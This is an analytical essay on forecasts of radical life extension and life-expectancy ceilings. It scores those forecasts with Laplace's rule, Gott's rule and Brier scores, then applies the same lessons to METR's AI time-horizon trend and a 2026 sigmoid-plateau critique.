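The best-known modern promise comes from Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing. As de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, pointed out, a person's remaining life expectancy depends on a race between ageing and medical progress. In the notation of Gompertz's rule, growing a year older multiplies the risk of death by exp(b). If death rates at every age are falling by a share ρ per year, progress multiplies it by about exp(−ρ). After t years the person's own risk is therefore

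h(t) = h(0) · exp((b − ρ)t)

When ρ is larger than b, the risk falls as the person grows older, and remaining life expectancy rises. With b at 0.1, the risk grows by about 10.5% with each year of age, so death rates must fall by about 9.5% a year to cancel that increase. De Grey rounds the figure to 10%.

The table follows an American woman of 65 who starts with a remaining life expectancy of 20.7 years, the 2023 figure. It recalculates her remaining years from each new year's death rates, assuming Gompertz's rule with b at 0.1. The "recent pace" column uses a figure from Olshansky's 2024 paper, a 30.2% fall in mortality after 65, or about 1.2% a year.

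| Age | Years left, no progress | Years left, recent pace (1.2% a year) | Years left, death rates falling 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| 66 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| 70 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| 75 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 23.0 |
| 85 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 25.4 |
| 95 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 27.8 |

Without progress, her remaining life expectancy falls by 0.8 years in the first year, rather than a full year, because she has survived the risks of being 65. Progress at the recent pace offsets only 0.1 of those 0.8 years. When death rates fall by 12% a year, progress adds slightly more than one year, which meets the usual definition of longevity escape velocity, and her remaining life expectancy rises by 0.2 years.

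Death rates would therefore have to fall about eight times as fast as they have been just for her to break even. At that rate, they would have fallen by more than 94% between 1990 and 2019 instead of 30%. According to Olshansky's paper, as quoted by Fight Aging!, another 30% fall would add only 2.5 years to life expectancy at birth.

The larger promises also require the fast pace to last. If death rates fell by 12% a year for ever, only 28% of women aged 65 would ever die under this model. That is absurd, if only because of accidents, and it shows how much the result depends on assuming endless progress.

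### De Grey's thousand-year-olds and Kurzweil's bridges

De Grey proposed repairing the damage that ageing causes, which he sorted into seven categories, instead of only slowing its accumulation. He thought this approach could lead to lasting progress. A first set of therapies that added 30% to healthy lifespan would give its users about 20 more years, during which researchers could develop a second set that added another 30%, and so on.

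This is also the basis for his most quoted claim, that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to live to 150. People who were already frail when the therapies arrived would spend years at high risk, and most would die, while people slightly younger would never become frail. The claim assumes that death rates at all ages fall by 10% a year indefinitely, a condition most retellings omit.

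Very long lives would follow if progress exactly cancelled ageing. The woman in the table would keep a yearly risk of death of about 0.9%, giving her a 45% chance of reaching 150 and about a 1 in 6,000 chance of reaching 1,000. It is doubtful whether anything could make death rates fall that fast.

In the paper, de Grey was more cautious about dates than his reputation suggests. He wrote that effective therapies for people were probably at least 25 years away and might take 100. He was more confident about mice, and thought it highly likely that researchers could triple the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years, given funding of perhaps $100 million a year. For a long-lived strain that normally lives three years, this would mean starting treatment at age two and keeping the mice alive until five.

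In a BBC article later in 2004, he wrote that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. That person would have been 85 in 2029, the earliest likely date his paper gave for the first therapies, so the two statements are barely consistent. By 2021 he was giving a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036.

In *Extrapolaholics anonymous*, de Grey (2006) called demographers overconfident for rejecting a huge rise in cohort life expectancy this century. He had suggested that people born in the twenty-first century, and perhaps the twentieth, might have life expectancies of 1,000 years or more. Prominent demographers ridiculed the idea.

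Theo Richel put similar questions to sixty gerontologists in 2003. In the title of his survey, he asks whether human life expectancy will quadruple in the next hundred years, which would raise it to more than 300 years by about 2103.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the same idea as a series of bridges. As Life Extension Magazine explains it, people should use current therapies to stay healthy long enough to benefit from later ones. Kurzweil has been readier than de Grey to name dates. In interviews around 2009, he said that in about 15 years, or by about 2024, medicine would be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every calendar year. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expected the most diligent people to reach that point by around 2030, about six years later than his earlier forecast.

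### Longer lives for worms and mice

Biologists have extended animal lifespans by amounts that would have seemed fantastic in the 1960s. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (Ringel, Ringel and Caplan, 2025), a defence of research on ageing, describes two of the most striking results. Silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, and epigenetic reprogramming, which partly resets old cells to a younger state, has more than doubled the remaining lifespan of old mice.

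In the best-known mouse experiment of this kind, published in 2024, treatment began when the mice were 124 weeks old. Untreated mice lived a median of about 9 more weeks and treated mice about 18.5. The treatment roughly doubled remaining life but raised total lifespan by only 7%, from about 133 weeks to 142.

Combining treatments has produced larger gains. In 2025 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that mice given two drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, lived about 30% longer than untreated mice. This was roughly the sum of the gains from rapamycin alone (15 to 20%) and trametinib alone (5 to 10%). De Grey's foundation combined four treatments in a study of 1,000 middle-aged mice. Some combinations helped, but the results fell well short of the foundation's goal of an extra year of life.

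What a 30% gain in mice would mean for people depends on whether the effect carries over as a percentage of lifespan or as a fixed amount of time. Thirty per cent of an American life is about 24 years, while 30% of a mouse's life is about nine months. Kurzweil has used the percentage. Life Extension Magazine quotes him citing estimates that restricting calories, which lengthens life in many species, might raise the human maximum from 120 to 180 years.

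De Grey argued against this kind of scaling, at least for drugs that imitate calorie restriction. In his view, animals that eat less live longer because they evolved to wait out famines. The length of a famine depends on the weather, not the species, so a long-lived animal should gain about as many months as a short-lived one, which is a much smaller share of its life. He therefore expected the drugs to give people little and wanted to repair damage instead. Of two long American studies of calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys, one found longer survival and the other did not.

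There are other reasons to expect smaller effects in people. The worm gene belongs to a system that lets young worms suspend their development when food is short, which people cannot do. Laboratory mice often die of cancer, so a drug that delays tumours can lengthen their lives considerably without slowing ageing as a whole. People already live far longer than other mammals of their size, which suggests that evolution has made some of the changes that lengthen life in mice.

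### Trials in people

No trial has shown that a drug lengthens human life by slowing ageing. Most have been too small and short to test this and have measured other outcomes. In a trial of rapamycin that reported its results in 2025, 114 people completed 48 weeks on the drug or a placebo. The drug did not reduce abdominal fat, the main outcome. Women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain. A larger American trial would test whether the diabetes drug metformin delays several diseases of old age. It was still short of money in 2025, about ten years after researchers proposed it.

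In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a first human trial of reprogramming, by the company Life Biosciences. The trial treats damage to the optic nerve, so success would show that partly resetting human cells can be safe and useful, but not that it extends life.

Ringel and colleagues see more promise in drugs already in wide use. Semaglutide and related drugs for diabetes and obesity help with more diseases than weight loss and lower blood sugar seem to explain, and one hypothesis is that they slow ageing. This is still unproven, since a drug can prevent several age-related diseases without slowing ageing.

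Generations says one reason for slow progress is that a therapy that extended life by 50% would take at least 50 years to prove. That overstates the difficulty. Suppose a treatment halves the pace of ageing from age 70. Seven years later, treated people would have the death rate of someone aged 73.5 instead of 77, which is about 30% lower if b is 0.1. A trial with several thousand people could detect that difference. The result would not show that the benefit lasts for decades, but it would be strong evidence. No treatment has yet produced such a result.

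### Failed, pending and impossible to score

| Claim | Due | Condition | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND panel, 1964: 50 more years through chemical control of ageing | About 2020, at even odds | None | Missed |
| British panel, 1969: ageing delayed and partly reversed | 1990 | Economic growth and stability | Failed |
| Kass, 1971: 20 to 40 more useful years for some people | 2000 | Research "full tilt" | Not reached; cannot be scored |
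| De Grey, 2004: remaining life of mice trebled | 2014 | About $100 million a year | Not reached; cannot be scored |
| De Grey, 2004: first 1,000-year-old 5 to 10 years younger than first 150-year-old | No date | Death rates falling 10% a year indefinitely | Cannot be scored |
| Kurzweil, about 2009: more than a year added per year | About 2024 | None | Failed |
| De Grey, 2021: escape velocity | 2036, at even odds | None | Not yet due |
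| Kurzweil, 2024: escape velocity for the most diligent | About 2030 | None | Not yet due |

Only three dated claims have come due and can be scored, and all three were wrong, unless the RAND date was really 2050. Brown-Séquard's undated claim makes a fourth.

It is reasonable to make a forecast conditional on funding, but the condition protects the forecast from failure unless someone checks whether the money arrived. De Grey's foundation had a few million dollars a year for most of the following decade, far less than he had asked for. Much larger sums later went to others. Google founded the ageing-research company Calico in 2013, and Altos Labs, which works on reprogramming, started in 2022 with $3 billion. If ten well-funded years are enough, those companies should have something like de Grey's mice by the early 2030s, though he could still object that they have not followed his plan.

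Supporters of life extension reply that the past is a poor guide because nobody had seriously tried to treat ageing before. Fight Aging! describes the industry as barely a decade old and points out that the last years of the century are seven decades away, about the same gap as between 1950s medicine and today's. On this view, the slow recent decline in death rates reflects the old approach of treating each disease after it appears.

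*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* collects responses from researchers on ageing to Olshansky's 2024 paper. Their main complaint was that Olshansky's paper stated the obvious, because they said nobody expects rapid gains without breakthroughs against ageing. Matt Kaeberlein, one of the researchers, thought the evidence fitted a limit on "unmodified" human lifespan of 120 to 130 years for individuals and close to 100 on average.

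The reply is fair, because a trend in death rates from a period without treatments for ageing cannot show that such treatments are impossible. But that does not support any particular date. Olshansky and his co-authors concede that it is difficult to justify "any numerical estimate" of what future therapies will add, and that applies as much to Kurzweil's 2030 as to a forecast of zero. Some researchers avoid numbers for this reason. Nir Barzilai, who directs an institute for research on ageing in New York, told Fortune that he could not predict how long people might live in future and that the maximum today was about 115.

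### The bet on a 150-year-old

Steven Austad and Olshansky avoided most of these difficulties in a bet they made in 2000. Austad bet that someone would reach 150 by 2150, so that person must already have been alive, or nearly born, at the time. According to Discover, the winner's heirs collect, and Austad's side wins only if the 150-year-old is in reasonably good health and the proof of age is impeccable. The terms don't depend on how much money research receives or which treatment works.

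Austad and Olshansky started a fund of $300, planned to add $10 each every year, and expected it to reach $500 million. That would take an ambitious return of about 9.6% a year for 150 years. They gave no probabilities, but since they put in equal amounts, the bet makes sense for both only if Austad thinks a 150-year-old is more likely than not and Olshansky thinks the opposite.

Austad's reason was the "phenomenal progress" of the previous decade in understanding ageing in other animals, and he could not believe that another century would bring no improvement for people. If the yearly risk of death after age 110 stayed at today's level of about 50%, he would have almost no chance of winning the bet.

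He does not need escape velocity, however. If treatments halved the yearly risk of death after 110 to 25%, and 100,000 people born by 2000 reached that age, on average about one of them would live to 150. That would be a huge improvement on anything medicine has done for people of 110, but it is far less than de Grey or Kurzweil promised.

The bet will also give early signs of who is winning, because anyone who wins it for Austad must pass Calment's record of 122 years by about 2122. If nobody born by 2000 is still alive then, Olshansky's heirs can collect without waiting for 2150. Olshansky could also lose the bet even if his 2024 paper was right, because the paper makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing and the bet does not.

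### Forecasts that AI will bring the breakthrough

Recent promises of radical life extension differ from earlier, failed ones in relying on AI to do the research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made one of the most specific in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that "powerful AI", meaning systems more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields, would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He listed a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years among the possible results.

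The forecast period begins only when powerful AI exists. Amodei thought that could be as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so the earliest date for the doubling was between 2031 and 2036. In January 2026 he wrote that such AI might be one or two years away, which moves the earliest date to between 2032 and 2038. He gave no probability for the doubling. He also suggested that a lifespan of 150 might allow people to reach escape velocity, but warned that this might not be biologically possible.

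Amodei called the doubling "on trend" because life expectancy had almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75. This is the weakest part of his case, because the earlier doubling came largely from saving the young, which nobody can repeat. He partly acknowledges this when he says that the new treatments would have to be different. If medicine lowered death rates without changing how steeply they rise with age, it would have to cut them at every age to about 1/1,100 of their present level to move the average from 80 to 150. The only plausible route is a treatment that slows ageing itself, and nobody has yet shown that one works in people.

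Amodei's other arguments are better. Some drugs lengthen the lives of rodents considerably, and some turtles live for 200 years, so nothing in biology in general rules out much longer lives. AI could also plausibly find candidate treatments much faster than people do. Testing them is harder to speed up. A seven-year trial would use up most of his window, however quickly the drug was designed. He recognises this, and guesses that what researchers need most is a reliable biological measure of ageing, so that they can see whether a treatment works without waiting for people to die. Researchers would have to check such a measure against deaths before they could trust it.

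In a television interview in April 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that an end to disease was within reach, perhaps within the next decade or so. That forecast could come true without radical life extension. Olshansky estimates that curing every fatal disease would raise life expectancy only to about 90, because ageing would continue.

Hassabis also made a smaller, shorter-term forecast. In January 2025 he said he expected Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he founded to use DeepMind's methods, to have an AI-designed drug in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he said he expected this by the end of 2026.

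## How much the longevity record should move a forecaster

Nobody can score the newest promises yet, so a forecaster judging the next ceiling or promise has only the older record to go on. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession uses a run of past failures to estimate the probability that the next case will also fail. For life-expectancy ceilings that probability is high, but it depends heavily on how one counts the cases.

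### Fourteen ceilings and Laplace's rule

Suppose that every ceiling has the same unknown chance p of failing, and that before seeing any evidence a forecaster considers all values of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s failures in n cases, each value of p deserves a weight proportional to p^s · (1 − p)^(n − s). The weighted average of p, which is the chance that the next ceiling fails, works out as

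(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no cases at all, the rule gives 1/2. If all n ceilings have failed, it gives (n + 1)/(n + 2).

By one count, Oeppen and Vaupel's chapter in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency volume cites 14 ceilings that appeared between 1928 and 1990. They wrote in a 2002 paper that life expectancy had broken every limit from that period. With 14 failures in 14 cases, the rule of succession gives a 15/16, or 94%, chance that the next ceiling fails.

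The rule's main weakness, as Laplace himself pointed out, is that it ignores everything except the count. He used 5,000 years of sunrises to put the odds of another at about 1.8 million to 1, then added that anyone who understood what causes day and night should be far more confident. A forecaster usually also knows how far a ceiling lies above the current figure. A new ceiling of 88 years for Japanese women would be less than a year above their present average, and one of 150 would be more than 60 years above it, yet the rule gives both a 94% chance of failing. It also gives no date, so the 94% is the chance of ever failing.

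### One rise in life expectancy broke them all

The rule wrongly treats the ceilings as separate trials. Only nine authors or institutions produced the 14 publications, with three coming from the United Nations, and some forecasters borrowed their numbers from others. More importantly, one long rise in life expectancy broke all the ceilings. If death rates in old age had stopped falling in 1960, most of the later ceilings would still stand.

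Statisticians allow for such dependence by calculating an effective number of cases. If the outcomes of any two cases have a correlation of r, then n cases carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 14 ceilings are worth 2.9 independent cases, and with 0.5 they are worth 1.9. Nobody can measure the correlation from a list in which every outcome is the same, but the history suggests a similar answer. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a French critique of the straight line, distinguishes the fight against infectious diseases from the later and slower progress against cardiovascular disease. If each of these broke one batch of ceilings, the record contains about two independent surprises, or three if falling death rates after 80 count separately. Laplace's rule then gives 75% or 80%.

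With so few cases, the starting assumption matters too. Another common choice gives more initial weight to values of p close to 0 or 1, which changes the formula to (n + ½)/(n + 1). This raises the result from 75% to 83% for two cases, but only from 94% to 97% for 14.

A forecaster who starts at even odds should therefore end up at about 3 or 4 to 1 that the next ceiling will fail, instead of 15 to 1. Someone with good independent reasons to trust a ceiling should multiply their odds of failure by a similar factor, which would raise a 10% chance to between 25% and 31%.

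### Who made the list

Oeppen and Vaupel compiled their list to show that ceilings fail. Sanderson and Scherbov (2004), who admired the 2002 paper, describe the list in *Putting Oeppen and Vaupel to Work* as an addition to the evidence for the straight line. A list compiled by collecting failures would contain only failures whether nearly all forecasters were wrong or only a third of them.

The Social Security Administration's literature review includes a limit missing from the critics' list. In 1991 Kenneth Manton, Eric Stallard and Dennis Tolley estimated that life expectancy could reach 95 to 100 years if people controlled risk factors such as smoking, weight and blood sugar as well as possible. No country has come close to that, so the limit has hardly been tested. But a list that left out every high limit would make the record of ceilings look worse than it is.

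A fairer sample would include every forecast from one source. The same review gives the errors in 26 forecasts of life expectancy in 2000, made between 1952 and 2000 by the US Social Security Trustees, who report on the public pension funds. For men, all 26 were too low. For women, the six forecasts up to 1978 were too low, by up to 3.9 years, and the 20 from 1980 onwards were too high, by up to 1.8 years. Olshansky argued in 1988 that the Trustees had first extrapolated the slow progress of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the fast progress of the 1970s. On this evidence, official forecasters tended to expect recent trends to continue, which made them too pessimistic at some times and too optimistic at others.

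International projections were also less one-sided than the ceilings. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) reports that underestimates were the most common error, but that errors in 25-year projections averaged only 0.52 years across countries when overestimates and underestimates were allowed to offset each other. The typical error in either direction was 4.3 years, partly because the starting-year estimates were already off by 1.8 years on average. Forecasts for rich countries may still have been biased. Life expectancy stagnated or fell in some places, including Russia after the mid-1960s, and forecasts that were too high there may have offset forecasts that were too low elsewhere.

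Selection affects the promises as well. People remember Brown-Séquard's injections and de Grey's claims about thousand-year lifespans better than they remember the 1960s experts who expected little from research on ageing. Extravagant promises were likely to fail whether or not that research was making progress, so their failure is weak evidence against a modest claim, such as a prediction that a drug will delay several diseases of old age by a few years.

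### Claims that can only fail and claims that can only succeed

A forecast that life expectancy will never exceed some ceiling, with no date attached, can be proved wrong but never proved right. The critics' list would therefore show no successes even if half of all such ceilings were correct.

Judging each ceiling against a stated population and deadline removes this problem. Seven ceilings are specific enough to judge this way: Dublin's, Whelpton's, the UN's of 1973 and 1982, Fries's, Olshansky's of 1990 and the official Japanese forecast of 1997. Five have failed on their own terms, while those of Fries and Olshansky still stand. Four of the five failed within 30 years of publication. Whelpton's 72.1 years lasted longer, since American men as a whole had reached only 69.9 by 1980.

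A single paper can provide evidence for either side. In 1990, Olshansky and his colleagues put the limit on life expectancy at birth at 85 years, and wrote that people aged 50 should not expect more than another 35 years without a breakthrough against ageing. Oeppen and Vaupel pointed out that Japanese women passed the limit for people aged 50 in 1996, but the limit at birth has held for 35 years.

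| Way of counting | Failures | Chance that the next ceiling fails |
|---|---|---|
| The critics' list | 14 of 14 | 94% |
| Three independent surprises | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Two independent surprises | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Seven specific ceilings, to date | 5 of 7 | 67% |
| The same seven, within 30 years | 4 of 7 | 56% |

A 75% to 80% chance of failure seems reasonable for an undated ceiling a few years above the current record. For a ceiling that only has to last 30 years, the chance is probably nearer 60%.

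An undated promise can come true but can never be shown to have failed, so only the three dated promises that have come due should be counted. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 4/5, or 80%, chance of failing. Those three all failed because no treatment slows human ageing, so one could also count them as a single case, which gives 67%. Both figures are too low, because the rule starts from even odds, and a claim that medicine will add 50 years to life by a given date was improbable even before any such promise had failed.

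The number of failed ceilings also does little to settle the current dispute among demographers. Caselli and colleagues note that optimists and pessimists both expect life expectancy to keep setting records but disagree about how fast. To judge the pace, a forecaster needs some idea of how long a trend is likely to last.

### How long a trend lasts

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for phenomena of unknown cause. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it will end within the next t years is

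t / (T + t)

Gott assumed that an observer encounters a trend at a random moment in its duration, and so is equally likely to be at any fraction of the way through. If the trend has already lasted for a time T, it will end within a further time t only if the observer is more than T/(T + t) of the way through, and the chance of that is t/(T + t). This chance is one half when t equals T, so the median forecast is that the trend will last as long again as it already has.

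The Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends the rule for cases of true ignorance, including trends in AI, and illustrates it with geysers. If a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the rule gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the next hour. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about 1 in 900 million.

The physicist Carlton Caves found a flaw in the derivation (*Predicting future duration from present age*, 2008). The argument works only for observers who don't know how old the trend is. Once they know, the forecast depends entirely on what they already believed about how long such trends last. Gott's formula is correct if a trend's yearly risk of ending is 1/T, where T is its age in years. That risk falls as the trend ages, which is the reverse of Gompertz's rule for people.

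Caves's earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, applies the rule to Gott himself. He was 46 in 1993, so the rule gave him a 1 in 3 chance of living past 139. The rule fails here because human lives have a known time scale, and Caves would use it only where no such scale exists. Even a little knowledge can improve on it. The Chicago White Sox won baseball's World Series in 1917 and not again until 2005. In 1996 the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while assuming a 1 in 30 chance each year gives 26%.

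By 2002, record life expectancy had risen in a straight line for 162 years. Under the rule, the trend had a 20/182, or 11%, chance of breaking within 20 years, and a 73% chance of lasting the six decades required for Oeppen and Vaupel's forecast of a life expectancy of 100.

These figures depend on when the trend began. Oeppen and Vaupel's series starts in 1840, but the trend may not have started then. If the pace of progress changed around 1960, as some critics of the line argue, the trend was 42 years old in 2002, and its chance of breaking within 20 years was 32%. A forecaster in 2002 also knew that preventing deaths among the young could add little more to life expectancy, which was a good reason to put the chance of a break well above 11%.

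### Whether the slowdown was the break

The rule does not define what counts as an end, and a slow decade can be temporary. American death rates after 65 fell by 1.49% a year from 1936 to 1954, by 0.24% from 1954 to 1968, and by 1.78% from 1968 to 1982, according to the Social Security Administration. Many forecasters concluded during the slow years that the rise in life expectancy was over, just before it sped up.

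The current slowdown in record life expectancy has lasted longer than that one. Counting it as a break is reasonable, though a new leading country or a rapid recovery could still change that.

One break is limited evidence about the rule, since an event with an 11% chance happens about one time in nine. But it favours the view that the trend had started more recently than it seemed. A forecaster who gave a break a 32% chance rated it about three times as likely as one who gave it 11%, so someone who trusted the two equally in 2002 should now be about 75% confident in the first.

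A proper test of the rule would need many trends, chosen before anyone knew how long they would last. It would also need narrower forecasts than Gott's favourite 95% interval, which runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. Forecasts that wide are nearly always right but seldom useful. For the musical *Cats*, which had been running for 3,885 days, the interval was 100 days to 415 years.

### American forecasts and American lives

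Forecasts for the United States allow a more direct comparison, because several experts predicted the same quantity at around the same time. The Social Security Trustees' *2004 OASDI Trustees Report* gives three paths for life expectancy up to 2080. It calls the slow path "low cost" because pensions cost less when people die earlier. The table compares forecasts for 2024, interpolated between those for 2020 and 2025, with the actual figures from *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026).

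| Life expectancy at birth in 2024 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees' slow path | 80.1 | 75.5 |
| Trustees' central path | 81.2 | 76.8 |
| Trustees' fast path | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| Actual | 81.4 | 76.5 |

The central path was within 0.3 years for both sexes, and the slow path was too low by a year or more. Oeppen and Vaupel made no forecast for 2024, but their method gives one. The extended line reaches 90.4 years in 2024, and subtracting an American gap of one to ten years gives a range of 80.4 to 89.4. The actual figure for women falls near the bottom of that range, but it is hard for a forecast to miss with a nine-year range. Subtracting only the gap in 2000, about five years, gives 85.4, which is four years too high. About 3.3 years of that error comes from the record dropping below the line, and the rest comes from American women falling further behind Japanese women.

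Most of the forecasts in the Social Security Administration's review are for later dates. Lee and Lawrence Carter extended past declines in death rates at each age, as did Tuljapurkar and his colleagues. Two expert panels that advised the Trustees in 1999 and 2003 did much the same. Kevin White expected life expectancy in the United States to move towards the average of rich countries. The last column gives the yearly gain needed from 2024 onwards for each forecast to come true.

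| Forecast | Population | Life expectancy | Gain needed per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 2002 | Both sexes | 83.3 in 2030 | 0.72 years |
| Tuljapurkar and colleagues, 2000 | Both sexes | 82.9 in 2050 | 0.15 |
| Lee and Carter, 1992 | Both sexes | 86.05 in 2065 | 0.17 |
| Panel of 1999 | Both sexes | 85.2 in 2070 | 0.13 |
| Panel of 2003 | Both sexes | 84.4 in 2070 | 0.12 |
| Trustees, 2004 | Both sexes | 82.7 in 2070 | 0.08 |
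| Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002 | Women | 92.5 to 101.5 in 2070 | 0.24 to 0.44 |

American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year since 2000, compared with 0.17 per year between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, according to Caselli and colleagues. White's forecast has almost certainly failed. The forecasts that extrapolated death rates will come true only if life expectancy again rises at something like the older pace, which is plausible. To reach even the bottom of Oeppen and Vaupel's range, American women's life expectancy would have to rise at the pace of the old record line for 46 years, about three times as fast as it has since 2000.

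The Trustees may still be too cautious. *Mortality in the United States*, by Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, reports that the age-adjusted death rate fell by another 4.6% in 2025. In 2024 the rate fell by 3.8% and life expectancy rose by 0.6 years, so life expectancy for both sexes combined was probably at least 79.5 in 2025, compared with about 79.1 in the Trustees' central projection. Twenty years of accuracy also don't guarantee that the forecast for 2070 will be right, since the Trustees' 1952 forecast of women's life expectancy in 2000 was almost four years too low.

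### The price of confidence

Neither the Trustees nor Oeppen and Vaupel attached probabilities to their ranges, so nobody can check their calibration. For forecasters who do give probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating the probability they actually believe, so the measure does not reward exaggeration or false modesty.

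Imagine two forecasters who judged the seven specific ceilings when they appeared. The confident one gave each a 94% chance of failing, and the hedged one gave each 75%. A ceiling that failed costs the confident forecaster 0.06² = 0.0036 and the hedged one 0.25² = 0.0625. A ceiling that held costs them 0.94² = 0.8836 and 0.75² = 0.5625. With five failures and two ceilings still standing, their scores are

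Confident: (5 × 0.0036 + 2 × 0.8836) / 7 = 0.255

Hedged: (5 × 0.0625 + 2 × 0.5625) / 7 = 0.205

The confident forecaster put more than 50% on the correct outcome for five of the seven ceilings, yet scored slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time. But if Hong Kong's life expectancy counts as having broken Olshansky's ceiling of 85, six of the seven have failed, and the confident forecaster wins by 0.129 to 0.134. A few tenths of a year in one city can reverse the ranking, so seven ceilings are too few to show which forecaster was better calibrated.

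## What the record says about claims that AI has reached a limit

Seven ceilings are too few to give a failure rate that applies to AI, but the reasons they failed suggest four questions to ask about any claimed limit.

1. Which quantity does it cap? Many people thought Japanese women had broken Olshansky's ceiling of 85 years, which he had meant for both sexes combined.
2. How far is it above today's value? Life expectancy in New Zealand had already passed Dublin's 64.75 years when he published the figure.
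3. Which constraint is supposed to stop progress, and has anyone proved that it will? Most ceilings assumed that death rates in old age could hardly fall, which nobody had shown.
4. Has the same argument failed before? The United Nations replaced one broken maximum with another, which also broke.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-documented recent claim of an AI limit concerns the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

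METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt each task, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model several times on every task and fits a curve for p, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

The left side is zero when p is one half, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its chance of success varied among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

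The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### The sigmoid of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster and then slows towards an upper limit:

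h = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the horizon, d is the model's release date and γ is the upper limit. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, which fell on 6 June 2025, five months before the newest model in the data was released. If the curve was right, growth had already begun to slow.

That date also implies a limit, because a curve of this form reaches half its upper limit at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the limit could not be much more than four and a half hours.

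The sigmoid fitted the 15 horizons with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues had fitted their curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a percentage error the same weight whether the horizon is short or long. Errors in minutes give the most weight to the latest models, because their horizons are the longest. For example, missing GPT-5's horizon by 20% is an error of 27 minutes, while missing GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes by half is an error of 2. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair.

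They also offered an explanation for a plateau. Since September 2024, AI companies have trained models to reason at length before answering. Ge and colleagues treated this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

In the model, base ability (b) and the contribution of reasoning (r) each follow a sigmoid. According to the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The model's projections were similar to those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off.

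Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several sigmoids, spaced evenly in time, keeps growing rapidly until the last one passes its inflection point. They took the number of technologies as given, so their forecast of a plateau depends on assuming that no comparable breakthrough will follow reasoning. They acknowledged this and left it to others to judge whether another breakthrough was likely. They also said they meant only to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

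The four questions would have raised doubts in February. The quantity was clear, but the implied limit was less than twice GPT-5's horizon, so at the pace METR measured, models would reach it within about seven months of GPT-5's release. Ge and colleagues cited the high cost of larger models as a constraint but did not show that it would stop progress. Forecasters had often fitted sigmoids to unfinished trends before, with poor results.

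### Why early data rarely fix the top of a sigmoid

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from the equation for logistic growth, the commonest kind of sigmoid:

growth per year = k · (1 − y/L) · y

The upper limit L affects growth only through the factor 1 − y/L, which is close to 1 while y is far below L. Suppose that leading models have a time horizon of 2 hours and that horizons far below the limit double every 7 months. The table shows how much each of several possible limits would already be slowing growth.

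| Upper limit | Factor 1 − y/L | Doubling time at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.5 | 14 months |
| 20 hours | 0.9 | 7.8 months |
| 200 hours | 0.99 | 7.1 months |
| 2,000 hours | 0.999 | 7.0 months |

Only the limit of 4 hours would be easy to detect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that different assumptions about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by up to about 10%. A limit of 20 hours would change the doubling time by 11%, so the limit could easily go unnoticed.

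The problem gets worse if the true curve isn't logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which growth is exactly exponential until y reaches half its ceiling, L, and slows only then. Even perfect measurements taken before that point contain no information about L.

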